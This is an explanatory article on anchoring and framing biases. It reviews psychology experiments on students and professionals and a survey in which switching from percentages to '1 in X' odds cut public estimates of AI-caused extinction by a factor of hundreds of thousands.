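# Anchoring and framing biases in AI experts' estimates of existential risk

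## What anchoring and framing are, and which estimates are in question

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by a change in wording that should make no difference. Psychologists have studied both since the 1970s, mostly by asking students and members of the public about geography, prices or gambles. The same effects could distort estimates of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so researchers and officials who want a figure ask experts for their judgment.

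### Anchoring and its measurement

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) with what is now the standard example. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, called the anchor. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage. People who got a 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who got a 65 gave a median of 45%. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, repeated the experiment but asked for the number of African member countries instead of the percentage. With anchors of 12 and 65, the mean answers were about 26 and 48.

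To compare the strength of the pull across questions, one needs a common measure. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, supplied one. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities with no anchor in sight. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers then became the low and high anchors for a separate group, so that both anchors were values some unprompted person might well have given. (The account of the experiment in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of classic studies for simulation by AI agents, puts the groups at 53 and 103 students and the number of quantities at 15.) The anchoring index is then:

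anchoring index = (median estimate of the high-anchor group − median estimate of the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose an interviewer asks one group whether the probability of some disaster is above or below 2%, asks another group whether it is above or below 42%, and then asks everyone for their own estimate. If the median answers are 6% and 18%, the anchoring index is (18 − 6) ÷ (42 − 2) = 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3, meaning that each extra ten points on the anchor added three points to the answer. The index is 0 if the anchor had no influence and 1 if the answers moved as far as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune experiment, it is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports that Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean index of 0.49 across their questions. Its own online experiment, with about 13,000 predictions, found a mean of 0.61.

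Researchers still disagree about why anchors pull estimates toward them. On the adjustment account, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, a person starts from the anchor and, if it seems implausible, adjusts in steps until reaching the first value that seems acceptable. Because a range of values is plausible, people stop near the top of the range when they adjust down from a high anchor and near the bottom when they adjust up from a low one. The rival account, selective accessibility, attributes the pull to memory. A person who considers whether the answer might be 65% thinks of facts consistent with 65%, and those facts are still the easiest to recall when the person gives an estimate.

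Neither account is well established. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if people adjust step by step, hurrying them should leave their answers closer to the anchor. In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, they found no such effect. One weakness is that in the study on river lengths, the hurried group answered in about half the time but reported feeling hardly more time pressure than the others. The researchers think earlier work has already falsified selective accessibility, and they still expect some form of adjustment model to prevail. The results in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, also fit adjustment better than selective accessibility, but they are consistent with an account based on noise in people's judgments as well.

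The dispute has some bearing on experts. If people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible answer, an anchor can have a large effect when the range of plausible answers is wide. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) reviews a 1981 experiment by Quattrone and colleagues that found this pattern. Few questions have a wider plausible range than the probability of human extinction. If selective recall is the cause, expertise could strengthen or weaken the effect, because a specialist knows more facts that support a high number and more that support a low one.

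### When the pull of a number is a bias

Suppose an AI researcher who would have put the existential risk from AI at 1% reads that a respected colleague puts it at 10%, and the next day she answers 5% in a survey. The survey doesn't show why her estimate moved. The 10% may merely have stuck in her mind, in which case a 10 on a wheel of fortune would have moved her just as far. She may have treated the figure as evidence, assuming her colleague had reasons for it, and weighed it against what she already knew. Or she may have deferred to him, deliberately moving towards his estimate because she thought he was better informed, without considering his reasons.

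When a number affects people's estimates, the effect is plainly a bias only if the number is uninformative. Chapman and Johnson explain that if people agree a number is irrelevant and it still changes their estimates, nobody can defend the change as a rational use of information. They cite an experiment in which participants estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe after considering a number made from their own phone numbers. It can be reasonable to adjust an estimate toward an informative number. A forecaster who ignored every colleague's estimate would be discarding evidence, and a person who knows less than her neighbour often does well to rely on his judgment. Both could adjust too far, but showing that they had would require knowing how much weight the other estimates deserved.

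In ordinary conversation, people tend to assume, reasonably, that a questioner would not mention a number without a reason, so a participant may treat the experimenter's anchor as a hint. Part of what laboratories have measured as anchoring could be this sort of inference, and the newer evidence points that way. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, gives a large average difference between the compared conditions, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, but reduced or even null effects where the number was random. In the *Metastudy*, too, anchors that carried less information about the answer had less effect. The high index in *Fooling with facts* fits the same pattern, because most of the anchors there gave participants information about past values of the quantity they had to predict. However, Chapman and Johnson report that in two of their own experiments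 the anchor had a significant effect even on participants who called it uninformative. A real bias seems to remain after allowing for hints, but it is probably smaller than the reported averages.

AI experts rarely see a number that plainly carries no information before they answer a survey. They see colleagues' published estimates, results of earlier surveys, or examples in the questionnaire, all of which carry some information or appear to. Experiments on advice partly address this problem. A person gives an estimate, hears an adviser's number and then revises, and the size of the revision shows how much weight she gave to the adviser. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) excluded such experiments from their data on anchoring because a participant who has already committed to her own number has two anchors. A single survey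 answer comes with no earlier estimate for comparison, so it cannot show whether the respondent's estimate changed, let alone why.

### Framing

The classic example of framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although saving 200 of 600 people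 is the same outcome as losing 400. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to a tendency to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and to accept it when they look like losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

In the disease problem, respondents choose between options whose probabilities are given. Experts on AI risk have to estimate the probability themselves, so the result applies to them only by analogy. A less famous experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* is closer to their task. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a value that they thought had a nine-in-ten chance of being above the truth, or of being below it. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that the truth lay above or below them. If the form of the question had made no difference, the second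 group would have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. Neither group was accurate. Events to which the first group had in effect given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, and events to which the second group gave a 34% chance on average happened 26% of the time.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people asked to state a probability start from 50%, or from the value in the question, and adjust too little. Surveys on existential risk nearly always ask for a probability directly. If respondents also start near 50%, someone whose considered view is 1% could give an answer well above that.

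A difference between estimates given under two wordings counts as a framing effect only if both wordings ask about the same event. "Extinction" and "extinction or permanent disempowerment" are different events, and the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a higher estimate for it is not a sign of bias.

### Percentages, odds and orders of magnitude

The response format is the form in which an answer must come, for instance a percentage, "1 in X" odds or a menu of options. The same probability looks quite different in each:

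| Percentage | "1 in X" | Odds against |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million | 999,999 to 1 |

Because estimates of existential risk are so uncertain, it makes more sense to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, than by subtraction. An estimate of 5% is 50 times 0.1%, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude higher, while 0.1% is 1,000 times 1 in a million, or three orders of magnitude higher. Subtraction makes the second disagreement look trivial, because the gap is less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the first. The expected number of deaths shrinks by the same factors as the probability, which weakens the case for spending money on prevention. Disagreements this large do occur. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of the non-zero estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about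 1 in a million to 37%. For probabilities near 100%, it is better to compare odds, since 90% and 99% look close but are odds of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1.

The anchoring index has the same weakness because it also uses subtraction. With anchors of 0.1% and 10% and median answers of 0.2% and 5%, the index is 4.8 ÷ 9.9, or about 0.48. Taking the logarithm of all four numbers first gives 0.70. The ordinary index can therefore make an anchoring effect look middling even when the median answer shifts by a factor of 25, as it does here.

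The format of an answer may also determine which numbers can act as anchors. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment in which Toronto residents considered whether they would pay $25 or $200 to clean up some lakes. Those who then estimated the average contribution gave $14 after the low anchor and $36 after the high one. Others estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and the anchor made no reliable difference to their estimates (24% against 29%). The two questions differed in substance as well as in units, so the result is only weak evidence that a published percentage would not anchor an answer given in odds.

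### Whose estimates

The estimates at issue come mainly from AI researchers, AI risk specialists and superforecasters. AI researchers publish technical work on AI, whether or not they are interested in its risks, and large surveys have polled thousands of them. AI risk specialists work on studying or reducing risks from advanced AI as their job. Superforecasters are generalists who have been among the most accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments. The groups can overlap, but their expertise differs. AI researchers know how the systems work, risk specialists know the arguments about catastrophe, and superforecasters know how to turn scattered evidence into a probability, but no group has a track record of forecasting extinction.

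In a February 2026 survey, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Most had already concluded that the risks deserve their attention, so the figures do not represent expert opinion in general. Respondents also had different outcomes in mind. One put extinction itself below 10% and most of the danger in disempowerment, and another did not count a future as disempowerment so long as human preferences still shaped it. Some had read other attendees' memos before answering. The memos were largely about priorities, and the answers do not show whether reading them changed anyone's estimate.

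Knowledge of AI might protect experts from anchoring when they estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, but the supporting evidence comes from a different kind of question. In the *Metastudy*, people who felt that they knew more about a subject showed less anchoring, but they were estimating quantities with known values, where knowledge directly narrows the range of plausible answers. Knowing how to train a model does not narrow the range for extinction in the same way, and no outcome will correct an AI researcher whose estimate is wrong. Warning experts about anchors may not be enough, since warnings to ignore the anchor failed in both of the experiments that Chapman and Johnson cite, although the *Metastudy* found that debiasing did reduce the effect. Survey organisers also cannot simply recruit people who resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues pooled 41 studies and found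 that a person's susceptibility on one question barely predicted their susceptibility on the next, with an average correlation of about 0.13.

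## Experiments on professionals in other fields

Psychologists have tested estate agents, car dealers, lawyers and physicians for anchoring and framing effects, using problems from each profession's work. Most were about as easy to influence as students. In other experiments, people who knew more about a subject anchored less. Both results can be true because the two kinds of experiment tested different kinds of knowledge.

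### Estate agents, car dealers and judges

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had 21 estate agents and 48 business students value a house that independent appraisers had put at $74,900. Participants could inspect the house, and they received a packet of the information agents normally rely on, including the prices of neighbouring properties. The packets differed only in the listing price, which was $65,900 in some and $83,900 in others. Agents who saw the low price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and agents who saw the high one at $75,190. The students' averages were $63,571 and $72,196. With means in place of medians, the anchoring indexes are:

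agents: (75,190 − 67,811) ÷ (83,900 − 65,900) = 7,379 ÷ 18,000 = 0.41

students: (72,196 − 63,571) ÷ (83,900 − 65,900) = 8,625 ÷ 18,000 = 0.48

Each extra $1,000 on the listing price added about $410 to the agents' valuations and $480 to the students'. With only 21 agents, this difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with a more expensive house, valuations again rose with the listing price in both groups.

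The agents clearly used the listing price, but it is less clear that they were wrong to. Owners often base a listing price on an appraisal, so it is not surprising that agents took it into account, as *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) pointed out. It looks worse that the agents tended to deny using it, while the students were readier to admit it. Later studies also found that property professionals relied heavily on the seller's figure. *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (Black, 1997) found that expert negotiators often gave little weight to pricing information that was hard to process, and based their expectations on the asking price. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports an anchoring index of 0.67 for estate agents, well above the 1987 figure.

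Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, disguised their experiment as a request for advice. The experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to German car businesses and asked 60 men, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, whether a dent was still worth repairing. All had more than five years' experience, and most had more than ten. They could inspect the car and were told its age and mileage. The experimenter then told some that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000 marks. He asked each man whether this was too high or too low, and then what the car was worth. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks for an owner selling to a dealer and 4,500 for a customer buying from one.

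Half of the experts gave their estimate straight away. They averaged 2,520 marks after the low anchor and 3,563 after the high one, an index of 0.47. The other half first heard that a friend of the experimenter doubted the price, and had to give reasons against that price. Their averages were 2,783 and 3,130 marks, an index of 0.16.

Tact could explain part of this. A mechanic may not want to insult a customer who thinks highly of his car, and the friend's doubts make it easier to be frank. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer replied that tact could not explain why the low anchor also lost some of its effect, since no owner would be offended to hear that his car is worth more than he thought. Their reply seems right, although each average comes from only 15 people.

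In the property and car experiments, the anchor came from someone who might have known the item's value. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tried to rule this out with German legal professionals. In their first experiment, 42 participants read about a rape case and imagined a journalist phoning to ask whether the sentence would be above or below one year for some participants, and three years for others. In the second, 39 participants read a prosecutor's demand that they were told was random. In the third, 52 participants rolled a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's demand, in months, for a shoplifter. The dice were secretly loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who rolled a 9 gave 7.8 months.

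*Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a similar experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered his demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months.

| Who estimated what | Anchors | Average answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents, value of a house | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,811 and $75,190 | 0.41 |
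| Students, value of the same house | $65,900 and $83,900 | $63,571 and $72,196 | 0.48 |
| Car experts, value of a car | 2,800 and 5,000 marks | 2,520 and 3,563 marks | 0.47 |
| Car experts who first gave objections | 2,800 and 5,000 marks | 2,783 and 3,130 marks | 0.16 |
| Legal professionals, after a journalist's question | 12 and 36 months | 25.4 and 33.4 months | 0.33 |
| Legal professionals, after throwing dice | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 0.42 |

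Except where the car experts first gave objections, the professionals' answers moved by a third to a half of the distance between the anchors. That is not far from the mean index of 0.49 that Jacowitz and Kahneman found with students. The dice result is the hardest to justify, because nobody could think a dice roll was evidence about a shoplifter. It also fits poorly with *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which found that random numbers have a reduced effect or none. But the lawyers treated the total as a prosecutor's demand, which courts normally take seriously, so they may have responded to the prosecutor's role as well as to the number.

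### How large the effect is across studies

Experiments this small can exaggerate an effect, especially if journals prefer striking results. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals. On average, groups given a high anchor differed from those given a low one by 0.91 standard deviations, and groups given any anchor differed from those given none by 0.58. Correcting for studies that had probably gone unpublished lowered these figures to 0.62 and 0.40. The three experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* had effects of 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80, all above the corrected average of 0.62 for high versus low anchors.

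Bystranowski and colleagues had predicted that professionals would anchor less than laypeople, and they found at most a slight difference:

| Comparison | Laypeople | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Neither gap is statistically significant, but both point the same way, as does an earlier meta-analysis of negotiation experiments by Orr and Guthrie (2006), which Bystranowski and colleagues discuss. Expertise may therefore help a little. The comparison is also crude. Few researchers have put lawyers and laypeople through the same experiment, so it mostly draws on experiments with different cases and anchors, and it counts law students as professionals.

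Results for professionals also vary widely between experiments. The meta-analysis includes three comparisons of high and low anchors by Franck and colleagues (2017), who tested experienced international arbitrators, with around 100 in each comparison. The effects were 1.75, 0.36 and 0.03 of a standard deviation, which range from very large to almost zero. Any one of these comparisons alone would give a badly mistaken idea of how arbitrators respond to numbers.

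Beyond the law, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds that the average effect stays large after a correction for extensive publication bias. The effect is smaller, or absent, for anchors that measure something different from the quantity in question and for numbers that people just happen to see. The effect of numbers seen in passing has replicated worst. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, concluded that the claimed effect does not hold up. Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments.

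If an AI researcher reads that chip prices rose by 40%, that number probably won't affect her estimate of extinction risk an hour later. A colleague's estimate that the risk is 40% is more likely to anchor hers, because it answers the same question in the same units.

### When knowledge reduces anchoring

Wilson and colleagues asked 116 students to draw a number from a bag. The students thought the number was random, but everyone in the anchoring groups drew 1,930. Some compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. All then estimated the number of countries in the United Nations, which was 159 at the time. The anchor raised the estimates of students who said they knew little about the subject, but not of those who said they knew a lot. Wilson and colleagues think the knowledgeable students remembered an answer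 they believed was correct, so they did not need the number from the bag.

Self-rated knowledge is a weak measure, since confident people may just be more stubborn. *Knowledge matters* (Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann, 2013) reports four studies that did not rely on self-ratings alone. People who knew more anchored less, whether their knowledge was measured by an objective test or by self-assessment. Participants from the United States and India tended to anchor less on questions about their own country than on questions about the other one, and a similar pattern appeared within individuals. In the fourth study, giving participants information designed to increase their knowledge reduced anchoring. This is the best evidence that knowledge itself was responsible, rather than some trait of knowledgeable people. *What have I just done?*, an article on how people judge their own recent behaviour,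 cites further studies with the same result, including one on price estimates in Germany.

The kind of knowledge people have also affects how much they anchor. Smith and Windschitl, in *Resisting anchoring effects*, distinguished metric knowledge, such as roughly how many millions of people a country tends to have, from mapping knowledge, such as which countries have more people than others. A person can easily know that Nigeria has more people than Ghana but be wrong about both populations by a factor of three. In their first study, participants who had studied relevant information anchored less, and the reduction was associated with gains in metric knowledge. The second study used materials designed to improve each kind of knowledge separately, and only the gains in metric knowledge reduced anchoring.

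This largely explains why estate agents, car dealers and judges did so badly. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer point out in a footnote that expertise leaves anchoring unchanged only if it does not include knowledge of the true value. A student can learn the number of countries in the United Nations, but an estate agent cannot look up what a particular house is worth, and the prices of neighbouring houses leave a range of many thousands of dollars. Judges are in a harder position still, because the law usually permits a range of sentences and no later discovery shows which one was right. Much of what agents and judges know is how one case compares with another.

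The design of the house experiment may also have narrowed the gap between agents and students. Everyone received the prices of nearby houses, which is metric knowledge that agents would have had anyway and students would not. If the students had seen only the house and its listing price, they might have anchored much more than the agents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that professionals anchor, but weaker evidence that their knowledge doesn't reduce anchoring.

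Englich (2008) reports in *When knowledge matters* that the effect of knowledge depends on whether people compare the anchor with the target or merely encounter it beforehand, so the level of knowledge alone does not determine how strongly an anchor affects someone. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, prices influence amateurs steadily more as they become more precise, but extremely precise prices can backfire with experts, as when estate agents negotiate over a house listed at €978,781.63. Published estimates of AI risk are nearly always round figures, so this reaction is unlikely to protect AI researchers from anchoring.

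Prizes and warnings did little to reduce anchoring among people without relevant knowledge. In another experiment by Wilson and colleagues, offering a prize for the most accurate answer did not reduce the anchor's effect. In a further experiment with 408 students, they tested seven warnings that differed in detail and timing. Every anchored group still gave higher estimates than the group with no anchor. One group heard about anchoring only after answering and could then revise. These students lowered their estimates, but not enough to match the group with no anchor.

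Participants were also poor judges of their own susceptibility. In an earlier experiment in the series, 79% of those who had seen an anchor said it had not affected them. Their average estimate of the number of local physicians was 322, compared with 221 among people who had seen no anchor. An AI researcher's claim that she ignored the published figures is therefore weak evidence that she did.

Still, it would be too pessimistic to conclude that nothing reduces anchoring. Wilson and colleagues left knowledgeable students out of the experiments on prizes and warnings, so these results cannot show how a warning would affect an expert. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also associates incentives and debiasing measures with smaller anchoring effects across the literature.

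### Framing among physicians and philosophers

Physicians regularly weigh one risk against another, but in one experiment they were at least as sensitive as patients to how the risks were worded. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with conditions other than lung cancer to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance of being alive after five years, but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. Some participants read how many patients would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died. About 16% of the physicians chose radiation when the figures described survival, compared with about half when the same figures described deaths.

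Philosophers should be unusually well prepared for this kind of test, because they learn to separate an argument from its wording and some teach the standard examples. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and variants of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several lives by causing one death. They varied the wording of the disease problem and the order of the trolley cases. Both changes affected the philosophers' answers about as much as the other academics' answers. Requiring participants to pause and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. Neither did familiarity with the problems, a claim to have held a stable opinion beforehand, or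 self-reported expertise on the specific issue.

These experiments tested choices and moral judgments, not numerical estimates like those of extinction risk. A physician who prefers surgery under one description has not misjudged any number, because the experiment supplied the numbers. An AI researcher has to produce the number herself, and a change of wording might affect her estimate more or less than it affects a choice. The philosophers' results do weaken one common defence of expert opinion, that people who have thought about a question for years will recognise it in any wording.

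### Which protections AI researchers have

Knowing the answer protects best against anchoring, but nobody knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The next best protection is metric knowledge, a sense of the scale of plausible values. AI researchers have plenty of mapping knowledge, which is knowledge of how values rank. A researcher may be confident that a system that can copy itself to other computers is more dangerous than one that cannot, or that the risk is higher over a century than over a decade, and still not know whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. Statistics on the extinction of other species or on past industrial disasters could give her a sense of scale, but only if she accepts that they are relevant, and experts disagree about that.

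Limits on an answer help against anchoring only if they are narrow. A percentage has to lie between 0 and 100, but this rules out very little. Legal decisions provide a rough test of such formal limits, because a statute or cap sometimes confines the answer to a fixed range. Bystranowski and colleagues expected anchoring to be weaker in those cases. The effect was smaller with a fixed range than without one when they compared high anchors with low ones (0.75 against 1.07 standard deviations), but larger when they compared an anchor with no anchor (0.79 against 0.54). Neither difference is statistically significant, and anchoring persisted with and without a fixed range. A range helps an expert when evidence has already excluded most of it, as a dealer can exclude 50,000 marks for an old Opel, but evidence has excluded much less in the case of extinction from AI.

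Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that experts can trust their intuitions if their environment is regular enough to be predictable and they have had the chance to learn its regularities. Car dealers seem to meet both conditions, since they soon find out what an old car sells for, but they still anchored. None of the experiments on professionals compared people with more and less feedback, so feedback may still be necessary for resisting anchoring, even if it isn't sufficient. AI researchers quickly find out whether a training method works, but they get no feedback on extinction. Superforecasters have learned from hundreds of resolved questions, which may have taught them to distrust round numbers and dramatic claims. Those questions were about events within a few years, many of them of a kind that had happened before.

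AI risk specialists spend much of their time thinking of reasons why a number is wrong, as the car experts did, but this may not protect them from anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer also ran a second study, which is closer to the AI case because it asked for the probabilities of single future events. They asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that Oskar Lafontaine would be the opposition's candidate. The students believed that something like a wheel of fortune had chosen the anchors, which were 20% and 80%. The high anchor raised estimates by 0.65 of a standard deviation compared with the low one. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, and others listed three that it would not. Students who argued that it would happen gave estimates almost a full standard deviation higher than those who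 argued that it would not, but the anchor's effect was no smaller than among students who listed nothing.

Arguments and anchors thus acted as separate influences. A specialist who has just written a paper on how AI could escape human control has arguments for a high number fresh in her mind, and would probably give a higher estimate than if she had just written a rebuttal. Seeing a colleague's high estimate could raise hers further. Considering the opposite would help her against a high anchor only if she went through the arguments for a low number, and she might not do that while filling in a survey, even if she knows them.

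Many AI risk specialists, unlike the estate agents, already have a settled answer. Someone who has said "10%" in interviews for years can repeat it from memory, much as the knowledgeable students in the United Nations experiment seem to have done, so a number in a questionnaire might not affect her answer. Whatever influenced her original estimate would still be reflected in it, however, and the philosophers who claimed stable opinions were no more resistant to framing than the rest. AI researchers who first think about the question when a survey arrives have no settled answer to repeat.

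Experiments on probability judgments outside AI give little reason to expect AI experts to be immune to anchoring. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that anchors influenced doctors' estimates of the probability that a patient had a particular condition, a judgment for which doctors have training and at least some feedback. The closest question to extinction risk in these experiments is the likelihood of nuclear war. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter, describes surveys of more than 2,000 people on this topic between January 1985 and May 1987, chosen because most people had already thought about it and cared about it. Those who first considered a low probability gave lower estimates than those who first considered a high one. The respondents were not nuclear strategists, who might have done better, but strategists also had no earlier nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed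 powers on which to base an estimate.

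## Percentages against odds: an experiment on the public and its bearing on experts

The nuclear war surveys varied the number that people considered before they answered. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, also varied the form of the answer in a survey about human extinction, and the public's estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million. The survey accompanied the institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters argued about existential threats for four months, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Nobody seems to have published a version of the experiment with AI experts, so we can only infer how they would react, and people who know the data disagree.

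### One public, two estimates

The institute asked 912 college graduates for estimates as percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%). In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled wondering whether the institute had learned anything from the tournament that random people on the internet could not have provided.

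The institute went back to the same pool of people and this time first showed them about ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | The same as odds | Median in "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
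|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratio for AI is 30,000,000 ÷ 50 = 600,000. Among the 8 billion people alive now, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

These medians cannot both be roughly right. Even if the true probability lay midway between them in orders of magnitude, each would be wrong by a factor of about 775, the square root of 600,000. As the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (2026), at least one set of answers must be off by several orders of magnitude, and possibly both are. We cannot tell from the experiment which answers are wrong.

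The median for AI changed little as a share of the median for all causes, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. Medians can hide large changes in individual answers, but people seem to have kept their sense of how much of the danger comes from AI while completely changing their estimates of the total danger. In Smith and Windschitl's terms, their mapping knowledge held up, and they had almost no metric knowledge to begin with.

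Karger's explanation is that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. By his account, she said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%. She may have meant only that the risk was low but real, and picked a percentage that seemed to fit. If many survey respondents do the same, they have a phrase such as "unlikely" or "practically impossible" in mind, and their answer depends on which numbers they associate with it at that moment.

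### Two changes at once

The follow-up changed both the response format and the reference examples, so the drop could have come from either. An effect of the format alone would be a framing effect, because 2% and 1 in 50 are the same probability. The examples are anchors, because they showed people numbers such as 300,000 just before they gave their own estimates.

| Median for extinction by AI | No examples | Examples of rare events |
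|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | No data |
| "1 in X" | No data | 1 in 30 million |

titotal calls the whole drop anchoring, but the explanation covers both changes. Someone who thinks in "1 in N" terms will tend to think of lotteries and other very unlikely events, and the example of lightning reinforces this. Everyday percentages, on the other hand, nearly always lie between 1 and 100, so a request for a percentage may draw people towards answers above 1%. On this account the first survey distorted people's answers as well, and the 2% has no better claim than the 1 in 30 million to be what they really thought.

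The formats also differ in how easily people can give very low estimates. With "1 in X", they can make an estimate ten times lower by adding a zero. As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is about 0.0000033%, which few people would write without miscounting the zeros. Percentages also allow an answer of 0, which "1 in X" does not.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader suspected that the examples with tiny probabilities had lowered estimates more than the answer format had, and offered a small bet on it. The reader wanted to see one survey with the same examples written as percentages (50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning, 0.00001% for the newborn president), and another with "1 in X" answers but examples of more common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) and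 dying in a car accident (1 in 100). titotal expected the drop to persist with hardly any examples.

The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about these surveys. If the examples matter most, the percentages in the first survey should fall to tiny fractions of a percent, and the odds in the second should stay near 1 in 50. If the format matters most, the percentages should stay near 2%, and the odds should fall to one in thousands or millions. No one appears to have run either survey on extinction.

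The institute ran a partial test. Karger knew the objection that people who have just read a list of low probabilities will choose a low probability, so the institute tried a list without the rarest events. Several respondents then gave the lowest number on the list. Karger was unsure whether they were badly calibrated or were using that number to say that they thought the risk was very low. In both cases they took the number from the list, so the examples largely determined their answers. He did not report the new medians, so readers cannot calculate an anchoring index.

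Another weakness of the follow-up is that people had already answered the question once. Some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first estimates were too high. A separate group that answered twice in percentages would show how much people revise merely because someone asks again.

### Format or examples

One set of experiments did vary both factors, though not for extinction. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, had people estimate the likelihood of various hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". In one of the three experiments, some participants saw a risk ladder, which lists other risks in order of likelihood. In the other two, some saw a few risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and neither the ladder nor the comparisons weakened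 that effect. Comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events but changed estimates for more common hazards less.

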